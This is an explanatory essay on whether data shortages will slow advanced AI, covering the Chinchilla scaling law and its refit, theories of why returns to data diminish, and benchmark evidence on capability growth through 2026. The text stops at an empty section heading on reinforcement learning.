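# Data requirements and diminishing returns in scaling advanced AI

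## What does it mean to say that advanced AI needs more data?

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT learn subjects like grammar and organic chemistry from examples, not from rules written by programmers. A company gathers an enormous body of text, images and other material, and a training procedure adjusts the software until it can reproduce the patterns in that material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 experts, says the first training stage uses billions or trillions of examples, which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process over weeks or months. Most past improvement came from using larger models, more data and more computing power in this stage. Since January 2025, according to the report, a growing share has come from later training stages and from letting systems compute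 for longer before they answer.

People disagree about whether systems built this way could do better research than humans, and about how much new data that would take. One example can introduce most of the few technical terms needed to follow the disagreement.

### A model learns chemistry

Suppose a developer wants a model that can do chemistry, and starts with a textbook. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300,000-word textbook is about 400,000 tokens. The model is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. Given the words "sodium reacts with water to give sodium hydroxide and", the formula produces a probability for every possible next token. If "hydrogen", the next word in the textbook, gets a low probability, the training procedure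 adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. Pre-training, the first and largest training stage, repeats this process across the textbook and, in practice, trillions of tokens of other text.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, about 2.3 if it was 10%, and zero if it was 100%. Developers average this over a large test text, and lower is better. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual way of splitting the average into three parts. The first is a floor that remains because nobody can fully predict the next word of a sentence. The second comes from having too few parameters. The third comes from having too little data,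 and it is the only part that more data reduces.

A model with a low loss on chemistry books is good at predicting what chemists write. To make it good at solving problems, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure adjusts it according to each attempt's score. The score often comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right without needing a human solution. For example, if the exercise is to propose a molecule with nine carbon, eight hydrogen and four oxygen atoms, a short program can count the atoms in whatever the model proposes. Aspirin is one correct answer, but nobody has to supply it or any other solution in advance.

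*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025), from the research company FutureHouse, describes a model trained in roughly this way. FutureHouse took an existing language model with 24 billion parameters and, without further pre-training on chemistry, trained it first on 14,021 sample solutions written by another model and then on 640,730 graded problems. For each problem the model produced a group of answers, and the adjustment depended on how far each answer's score lay above or below the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, training pushes the model towards those two and away from the other six. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Such problems could make up 90% of a training batch. Graded problems are therefore a kind of data too, and a model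 can run out of useful ones as it improves.

Some of their verifiers also depend on laboratory data. Code could check a molecular formula, but to judge solubility the team used a second model to predict it, and that model's accuracy is limited by the measurements used to build it. They had no accurate checker for properties such as smell, or whether a substance passes from the blood into the brain. For these they used multiple-choice questions with answers from past experiments, so they could score the model only on molecules that chemists had already tested.

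### The disputed claim

People who say that advanced AI needs more data usually mean that present systems need a lot of data to learn. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue writes that a language model might need the equivalent of hundreds of textbooks to learn a new topic that a person can learn from one. The essay calls for data collection on the scale of the largest computing projects and recommends planning as though AI systems will keep needing this much data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) disagrees, arguing mainly that AI systems could themselves discover ways to learn from far less data.

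The full claim is that, to surpass human researchers, AI systems will need large volumes of data that nobody has yet collected, and that collecting it will take long enough to hold back progress. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two researchers in reinforcement learning, accept the first part but not the second. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they agree that further progress requires a new source of data, but they expect AI agents to produce it by acting in the world and observing what happens, in amounts far larger than everything humans have supplied. People can therefore agree that AI needs more data while disagreeing about whether collecting it will hold back progress.

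### Quantity, quality and coverage

"More data" can also mean buying different things. Forethought uses a division that it credits to Herbie Bradley, and each part has an example in medicine.

Adding data quantity means getting more data of a kind already held. For example, a company that owns a million chest X-rays paired with their written reports adds quantity when it buys another million such pairs from the same hospitals.

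Improving data quality means having better examples of skills the data already covers. The company could keep its first million X-rays and have senior radiologists correct the hurried reports using later biopsy results. Deleting the worst reports would also improve quality.

Data lacks coverage when knowledge or skills are missing from it. The hospitals may never have treated a patient with a certain tropical lung disease. Or the reports may state what the radiologist concluded but leave out where she looked first, what she suspected and why she dropped the idea. Forethought describes a similar case in finance, where a dataset contains finished spreadsheet models but not the steps taken to build them.

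The categories overlap. A second million X-rays will probably include a few diseases that the first million lacked, so quantity adds some coverage, though very inefficiently. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A more efficient learner could manage with fewer X-rays. It is much less clear how efficiency would help with a disease that appears in none of them, and willdepue argues that no gain in efficiency can replace data that does not exist. If the world is running out of fresh web pages, that is a shortage of quantity, and it has little bearing on whether a system could find a new cancer drug.

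### Matching human researchers and surpassing them

Forethought defines parity in AI research as the point at which a company would make about as much progress using its AI systems without human researchers as it would using its human researchers without any AI developed after 2020. The same test works for a cancer institute. The test compares total output, so a system could pass it through speed, wide reading and thousands of parallel copies while still needing far more examples than a graduate student to learn a new technique. Surpassing human research is a different goal, which requires making findings that human researchers with the same instruments would have reached much later or never.

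A developer who wants an AI system to match humans can draw on what humans already know, using textbooks and files or paying specialists to write problems or record themselves at work. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for roughly the best data that one can readily get from experts or from things they have built. Beyond that ceiling there is nobody to copy, so someone or something has to construct better examples from scratch. Similarly, Silver and Sutton think imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but probably cannot by itself produce a system that surpasses humans in many important subjects.

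Matching human experts and surpassing them are easily confused goals. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article that draws on both camps, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, objects that the data for mastering AI research does not exist yet, because too much of it is implicit knowledge or depends on studies that nobody has run. These are separate problems. Implicit knowledge is an obstacle to matching humans, since some humans have it, while the missing studies bear on surpassing humans, since nobody has their results. The amount of data needed to reach expert level is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed to go further, which could be larger, or much smaller if the remaining progress depends mostly on thinking.

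### Written accounts and raw measurements

The human record is everything people have written down or measured and stored, public or private. Much of it is written accounts, such as papers, textbooks, treatment guidelines and letters from hospitals to family doctors. The writer of each account decided what mattered and left out the rest. The record also holds raw measurements, such as the positions of the atoms in a protein, or the dated series of blood tests, prescriptions and outcomes in a patient's history. Measurements can contain patterns that the people who took them never noticed.

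The difference between the two kinds of data doesn't depend on file format. Narayanan and colleagues gave their model molecules in a chemical notation made of ordinary characters, which a language model can read like any other text, but they based the questions on the results of physical experiments. A hospital file usually contains both kinds, such as a doctor's opinion next to a potassium level.

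Token counts don't measure how much data lies behind a text. The sentence "the drug lowered blood pressure" takes a handful of tokens, but the trial behind it may have produced readings from thousands of patients over several years. A model trained on every published paper about the drug may have encountered almost none of those readings. Some knowledge is in neither the papers nor the trial data. willdepue describes tacit skills and undocumented procedures, most of which were never published, as the "dark matter" of the internet.

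### Four assumptions

The claim that surpassing human research takes large new volumes of data leans on four assumptions:

1. Learning will stay as data-hungry as it is now.
2. New knowledge cannot be derived from the existing record.
3. Data that a system generates cannot replace human data.
4. The world cannot be queried fast enough.

The first three each rule out a way to do without new data from outside. If the fourth also holds, the need for that data causes delay. A system that could run any experiment in an afternoon would still need the results, but it would not have to wait long for them. All four can hold in one field and fail in another, so evidence from mathematics does not show whether they hold in medicine.

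The assumption that AI learning is data-hungry concerns sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Transformer compares a teenager, who needs something like 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, with the self-driving company Waymo, whose cars needed many orders of magnitude more. The comparison overstates the teenager's efficiency because it leaves out some sixteen years of seeing and moving before the first lesson, but it does show that far more efficient learning is physically possible. Researchers could track whether machines are becoming more efficient by measuring, year after year, how many tokens the best training methods need to reach a fixed loss or test score. The assumption would gain support if that number stayed flat and lose it if the number fell steeply. The measurement has to separate data from computing power, because a method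 can reduce the need for one without reducing the need for the other. It also has to hold data quality constant, since Forethought thinks it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large fraction of the measured gains in training efficiency.

Silver and Sutton maintain that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. They ask the reader to imagine an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits. Getting from there to Newton, and from Newton to quantum mechanics, took experiments. Theorems are an odd inclusion in their list, though, because they can be derived by reasoning alone from axioms already in print. A system would provide evidence against their claim if it drew a result nobody had published from existing material, and a proof or experiment then confirmed it. A cleaner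 test would be to train a model only on what people had recorded up to a certain year and see which later discoveries it could reach. Failure to reach a discovery would support the claim only if the discovery depended on a fact nobody had yet measured. If the record contained all the necessary facts, the failure would instead show that the model reasoned badly.

Generated data comes in several forms, and critics and enthusiasts often have different ones in mind. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model. Sceptics in the Transformer article argue that models do not understand messy real-world settings well enough to write realistic data about them, and will not until they are trained on such data. Silver and Sutton share some of that doubt, since they expect models to outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data. But they exempt data from an agent's own trials, which improves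 as the agent does. The useful experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one on human data and one on generated data, and test both on tasks that resemble neither source. Repeating it over several generations would show whether the gains build up, level off or reverse. The results would depend heavily on how the generated data was checked. Success with a program that checks proofs would be weak evidence about hospital care, where no comparable checker exists.

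The time it takes to test an idea depends on the field. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in milliseconds, as Duraisamy (2025) points out in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. Biology is slower. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists delays such as culturing cell lines, breeding mouse colonies over many months, waiting for animals in disease models to age before getting a first meaningful result, and obtaining ethics and data approvals, which also takes months. When experiments have to follow one another, the total time is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. Robots and bigger laboratories fit more experiments into each round, and choosing experiments better may reduce the number of rounds, but neither shortens the time a mouse takes to age. Relevant evidence would therefore include the length of a round in each field, whether AI-guided projects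 need fewer rounds than others to reach the same result, and how well a quick substitute, such as a simulation or an early blood marker, predicts the slow outcome.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects factors other than intelligence to eventually limit what smarter systems can do for science. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* replies that, for most of these bottlenecks, nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed them up or get around them. That seems right, but a forecast needs a specific shortcut and an estimate of how much time it would save.

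## How much does each extra unit of data improve a model?

The assumption that learning will stay data-hungry can be put into numbers. Researchers train a few hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss of each, and fit a formula that predicts the loss of models nobody has trained yet. Such a formula is a scaling law, and the most widely used one is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

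Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements.

The loss consists of the floor E, the penalty A/N^α for having too few parameters, and the data term B/D^β for having too little data. B sets the size of the data term, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as data increases. Doubling the data would halve this term if β were 1, but with β at 0.37 it removes only about 22% of it.

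The terms are added together, so extra text does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from a model being too small. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the formula also assumes every token is new to the model, but text that a model has already read many times improves it less.

### Where the constants come from

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as model size and training data increase. They advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on bigger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and instead advised developers to double the training text whenever they double the model's size. They tested this advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The formula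 above comes from their work and is usually named after Chinchilla.

Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to technical details. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), these included which parameters Kaplan's team counted and how it tuned its training runs. The paper also altered Hoffmann's analysis in several ways and found that the advice still held.

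The constants needed more repair. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss off the colour of a dot. The original constants fitted these runs badly. Hoffmann's paper had rounded them too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, which the original team confirmed. The refitted law is

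L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's own value for the data exponent β was 0.2849. The old constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refit removes this inconsistency because its constants imply about 20.

### What ten times the data buys

For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the penalty for limited data is about 0.073. This is 2085.43 divided by 28,400, which is roughly 1.5 trillion raised to the power 0.3658. The penalty for the model's size is 0.082 regardless of the amount of text. Adding both penalties to the floor gives the predicted loss, and the same calculation works for larger datasets.

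| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 0.073 | 1.972 |
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 1.930 |
| 150 trillion | 0.014 | 1.912 |

Each tenfold increase in data divides the data term by 10^0.3658, or about 2.3. Halving the term takes 2^(1/0.3658), or about 6.65, times as much data. The first step in the table adds 13.5 trillion tokens and lowers the loss by 0.042, while the second adds 135 trillion and lowers it by 0.018. On average, each token added in the second step lowers the loss by about one twenty-third as much as each token added in the first.

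Because loss is a logarithm, it can be converted into the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gives to the correct next token. That probability rises from 13.9% to 14.5% and then to 14.8%, and would reach only 15.0% with unlimited text. These small gains in prediction may or may not mean small gains in ability.

The ceiling is low partly because the model stays the same size. A developer who kept to 20 tokens per parameter would train a model with 7.5 trillion parameters on 150 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so increasing both tenfold requires about a hundred times as much compute.

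These figures are also extrapolations. Hoffmann's experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens, and the 15-trillion row is thirty times that. The standard error of the floor E is 0.03, about as large as the whole data term at 15 trillion tokens. With Hoffmann's original constants, that data term would be 0.072, more than twice the refitted value, but the floor would be lower. The two fits therefore give different estimates of how much of the remaining loss more text could ever remove. The ratios are somewhat more reliable. Halving the data term takes between 6.0 and 7.4 times as much data if β is moved by one standard error (0.02) in either direction, though with Hoffmann's β it would take over 11 times as much.

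### Why published exponents differ

Published values for the data exponent run from below 0.1 to above 0.36, partly because of differences in method. Kaplan's team reported 0.095, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* was too low because Kaplan's formula had no floor. Under the refitted law, the predicted loss for a model so large that its size no longer limits performance falls from 2.88 at 1 billion tokens to 2.28 at 10 billion. This drop implies an exponent of about 0.10 if the loss is assumed to approach zero, but 0.37 if it is measured from the floor.

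The choice of formula can also affect predictions for larger datasets, even when the formulas being compared fit existing runs closely. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the effects of model size and data interact, whereas the Chinchilla law adds them separately. Both laws explain more than 99% of the variation in loss across the Farseer collection of training runs. But when predicting loss on datasets larger than those used for the fit, the Chinchilla law's error is more than twice the new law's.

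The exponent may also depend on the text itself. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that the statistical link between two words weakens with distance. A small dataset is enough to detect links between neighbouring words, but links between distant words are too weak to distinguish from noise. With more data, a model can use more of the preceding text to predict the next word with less uncertainty.

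If the statistical links between words fade with distance d as d^(-b), and the noise in estimating them falls with the amount of training data D as 1/√D, then the longest distance at which a model can use them grows as D^(1/(2b)). If uncertainty about the next word also falls with usable distance as d^(-g), the loss above its floor must fall as D^(-g/(2b)). Cagnetta and colleagues measured b and g from text and trained models, without fitting either to the learning curves being predicted. Their predicted exponent, g/(2b), was 0.185 for TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Small models trained on each set improved at about the predicted rate.

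With exponents that low, halving the data term would take more than 40 times the data for the stories and more than 130 times for Wikipedia. These figures may not hold for the largest models, because the experiments tested useful distances of only a few tens of tokens. Still, the results make it doubtful that one value of β holds for all text.

### Rare facts

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) shows that learning can slow down even for a very simple learner. Each example contains one fact, and the learner remembers every fact it has seen and fails on any it hasn't. If the facts are ranked from most to least common, the k-th appears with probability f_k, proportional to k^-(1+a) for some positive number a. This is a Zipf distribution, in which a few items are very common and an endless tail of others are rare. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern.

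The learning curve then follows in a few steps:

1. The chance that fact k is missing from n examples is (1 − f_k)^n, which is close to e^(−n·f_k).
2. This works almost like a switch. Facts much more common than one in n have almost certainly appeared, and much rarer ones almost certainly have not.
3. The boundary is at the rank K where f_K is about 1/n. Since f_K is proportional to K^-(1+a), K grows as n^(1/(1+a)).
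4. Future mistakes come from facts beyond K. Adding up k^-(1+a) from K onwards gives a total proportional to K^-a.
5. Putting step 3 into step 4, the share of new examples that turn on an unseen fact falls as n^(-a/(1+a)).

The error rate is the share of questions the learner gets wrong, weighted by how often each one comes up. There are infinitely many rare facts, so most facts remain unseen however large n is. To match the refitted exponent of 0.3658, a would have to be about 0.58. With ten times the data, the learner would then know about 4.3 times as many facts, but its mistakes would fall only by a factor of 2.3 because the new facts come up so rarely.

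Specialised knowledge is therefore learned last. Suppose one sentence in a million in a general collection of text concerns asthma inhalers, and one in ten billion concerns a particular inherited enzyme deficiency. The learner would typically need ten thousand times as much text to encounter the second subject as the first, so adding general text is a very inefficient way to teach rare facts. However, these frequencies depend on the dataset. The deficiency would come up often in the files of a clinic that treats it, which is why choosing examples well can improve a model faster than the power law predicts. Coverage remains a problem, because a fact that nobody has recorded has a frequency of zero and no amount of text will include it.

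Hutter's model is limited because its learner can't infer anything. A chemist who understands a family of compounds can predict how an unfamiliar member will behave, and a good model might do the same. Hutter calls the setup "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, and he doesn't know whether his exact exponent holds outside it. The shape of the curve also depends on how the knowledge is organised. With a fixed number of equally common facts, errors would fall exponentially. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with one that learns from data built from layers of hidden rules. The second learner's curve can be S-shaped, with little progress until it has enough examples to work out the rules. If much of science follows from rules a model can learn, the model won't need separate examples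 of many rare facts.

### Skills learned in discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply similar arithmetic to skills. They suppose that a model either has or lacks each skill, such as continuing a numbered list, and that it acquires a skill once the training data contains enough examples that use it. If the usefulness of the skills follows the same kind of Zipf distribution, the data exponent is again a/(1+a). If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is a.

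A smooth loss curve can hide many abrupt gains. In one experiment, researchers trained small neural networks on 500 puzzles, some of which appeared far more often than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an even or an odd number. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, each one fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. However, the researchers had built discrete skills into the data, and natural text may not contain them.

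The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 predictions by the smallest model in the openly published Pythia family and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same skill. On a logarithmic plot, group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24. Their theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but only a weak test of it. Most individual tokens also became easier to predict gradually, over several model sizes, which fits the theory only if each token depends on many units.

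The refitted scaling law is a sharper test of the theory, which predicts that a size exponent of 0.3478 should come with a data exponent of 0.3478/1.3478, or about 0.26. The refit gives 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The theory matches Hoffmann's original constants better (0.25 predicted and 0.28 fitted), so correcting them widened the gap. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which the discrete-unit model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The idea of discrete skills may still be right, but the simple version, in which the skills are independent and learning time depends only on frequency, looks wrong.

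### Explanations that do not need rare facts

A power law in model size can arise for a different reason. A language model represents each token, or each more abstract feature of a text, as a direction in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. It has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, so their directions overlap and partly interfere with one another. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) shows that when many directions share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. In a small artificial model, the loss therefore fell roughly as 1/m whether or not feature frequencies followed a power law, provided the frequencies were not too skewed. Across four families of real language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the expected 1.

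This weakens one argument for the long tail, because a power law in model size no longer implies that knowledge follows a power law. But it doesn't directly show the value of more text, because the 2025 paper explains the model-size term, A/N^α, and leaves dataset size for later work.

A 2026 paper by several of the same authors does address training on more text. It attributes the slowdown to the softmax, the last step of the model, which turns raw scores into probabilities. To be nearly certain of the next token, a model needs scores that are far apart. If s is the spread of the scores, the loss over a wide middle range is proportional to 1/s, and the rate at which training increases s is proportional to 1/s², so s grows more slowly as the model becomes more confident. As a result, s grows as the cube root of training time, and the loss falls as time to the power −1/3. During a single pass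 over fresh text, training time is proportional to the amount of data, so this would look like a data exponent of 0.33.

Liu and colleagues found exponents close to 1/3 in the Pythia models and in Olmo, another open family. The refitted exponent of 0.37 is less than two standard errors from 1/3. Liu and colleagues also found an exponent of 1/3 in an artificial model whose data had a long tail, so the tail made no difference there. The derivation ignores the noise of real training and applies only while the model is neither very far from the right answer nor very close to it.

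### What would tell them apart

The most direct test would be to train the same kind of model on several artificial datasets that differ only in how quickly the frequencies of facts fall off. The data exponent should differ between datasets if rare facts cause the slowdown, and stay near 1/3 if the softmax causes it. Cagnetta and colleagues found different exponents for two kinds of text, which counts against a universal value. But they trained a separate model on each amount of data until data was the limit, whereas the softmax result comes from following single training runs over time, so each result could be correct for its own case.

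Training a model on the same text a second time would help separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. Hutter's learner gains nothing from repeated text, while a model limited only by training time should gain almost as much from it as from new text.

Researchers could test for discrete skills by planting invented facts in the training text at known frequencies and repeating each run from several random starting points. The discrete account predicts that each fact will be learned abruptly, and that a fact ten times rarer will need about ten times the data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) instead predicts that models will learn many units gradually and in parallel. Michaud and colleagues had only one run for each model size, so they could not rule out that some of the sudden jumps they saw were noise. To test for shared dimensions, researchers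 could make the frequencies equal and vary only the model's width, m. If the loss still falls as 1/m, a long tail in the frequencies can't be the reason.

Changing the learner may be the most useful test. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss could fall faster with a better training procedure, or with an output step that avoids spreading probability over the whole vocabulary at once. If either changed the exponent on the same text, the 6.65-fold increase in data needed to halve the data term would partly reflect current methods, and AI researchers could reduce it without collecting new documents.

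## Do smaller gains in prediction mean smaller gains in ability?

According to the refitted scaling law, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 150 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion barely improves its predictions. But people use language models to write programs or check proofs, and prediction loss doesn't measure how well the models do that.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scaling laws themselves are bad news. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he uses the exponents that Kaplan's team published in 2020 to calculate that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power, or about 2,000 times as much text if data is the limit. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that companies have already increased compute a millionfold and halved the loss once. He said a second halving would take another factor of a million, and a third would probably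 be "game over".

Halving the loss is a strange target, though. The refitted law has a floor of 1.82, so no amount of spending could halve a loss of 1.93. It is more useful to ask how much ability a model gains from reducing the small part of the loss above that floor. Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than the standard measures do.

### How small gains can compound

Ability could grow faster than prediction because useful work takes many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and fails the whole task if it makes a single mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t. Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

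t = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 10 | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% halves the number of mistakes, and so doubles the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. If a model's task length doubles every year from 1 step to 16, its step accuracy goes from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Someone who saw only those percentages would conclude that progress was coming to an end.

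However, the formula doesn't show how much data it takes to halve the error rate. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the data term in the scaling law, task length would grow as D^0.37. Ten times the data would then make tasks about 2.3 times as long, and each doubling of task length would take 6.65 times as much data. Task length would have no upper limit, but each extra token would add less than the one before.

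That proportion is only a guess. Step errors could fall faster than the data term, or stop falling at a level that more text can't reduce. If one step in a thousand still went wrong however much text the model trained on, the longest task it could finish half the time would never exceed about 693 steps.

### Long tasks in practice

The formula also assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, regardless of what happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long but easy task. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or recall facts from training.

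All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in this test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have had about a 50% chance of reaching turn 69 without one.

Earlier mistakes caused the model to make more mistakes. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong totals and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Very large models stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns if their history was correct, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy.

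Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also helped when the researchers gave a model many words at once and asked for the sum. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably manage four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best model, 432. Much of the difference between V3 and R1 comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so this large gain in ability did not depend on another huge collection of text.

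Larger models also lasted for more turns, and the gains did not visibly slow as size increased. However, the researchers had at most four sizes from any one family and chose not to fit a scaling law to them. They describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. Adding up numbers is very different from research, where there may be several good plans and a mistake may be easy to undo.

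### Measured progress since 2023

The research organisation Epoch AI finds that measured progress in AI ability has sped up, whereas it should have slowed by now if falling returns in loss carried straight over to ability. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch fitted two straight lines to the record scores. The best fit has a break on 8 April 2024, with gains of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The date is uncertain by many months, and the speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3.1 times.

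A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data to 1 September 2026, found that reasoning models have raised the record by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the models before them. The record stood at 126 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and at 162 after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

It's hard to say how much ability a point on this index represents. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model behind the index determines the size of each step, so a straight line on the index doesn't prove that ability is growing at a constant rate.

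METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability in a more natural unit, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR figures that Epoch AI collected, the horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If models were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, their failure rate per minute would have dropped from about 12% to about 0.24%. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months. After revising its tasks in early 2026, it estimated that recent growth was much faster.

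These measurements become less certain as the tasks get longer. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1.8 to 20 hours. Globaia, which tracks the series, gives a horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026 and notes that METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable. The growth from minutes to hours is far too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the latest points are a poor guide to whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

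Anyone who needs a reliable system also can't learn much from the 50% threshold. Ord once proposed that a constant failure rate explains METR's results. An AI that completes 70-minute tasks half the time would then complete one-minute tasks about 99% of the time. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he says Gus Hamilton has since shown fairly convincingly that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's model and METR's give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an AI can complete 99% of the time.

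The speed-up may not extend to every kind of work either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three: the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The exception is WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. But the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Ord suspects that benchmarks now overstate how good models are at everything else.

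### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

While these measures were rising, some of the largest training runs disappointed. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after pre-training it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. It charged 15 times as much for input text as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch, who believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic and saw this as "a big disaster". Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth also used unusually large amounts of compute but did not clearly beat the best rival models.

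GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the Capabilities Index, higher than any earlier model without reasoning training. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic had released three days earlier, overshadowed it with a score of 141.8.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* defends GPT-4.5's large training run by comparing its gains with those of Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so differences in training technique between them should be small. Extrapolating from these models suggests how much a tenfold increase in compute should improve benchmark scores, and GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least that much. This is weaker support than it looks, because almost two years passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and Ord cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of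 three each year. With almost two years of such progress as well as ten times the compute, GPT-4.5 should have beaten the extrapolation by a wide margin.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which had never happened before between successive GPT models. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. New reasoning methods made the later stages far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be matched for $22 million, with $20 million spent on pre-training and $2 million on the new methods. Epoch calls the tenfold saving in pre-training a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

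OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough high-quality data for the later training stages. The comparison therefore shows that pre-training had become a less efficient use of resources than the new methods, not that it had stopped working.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

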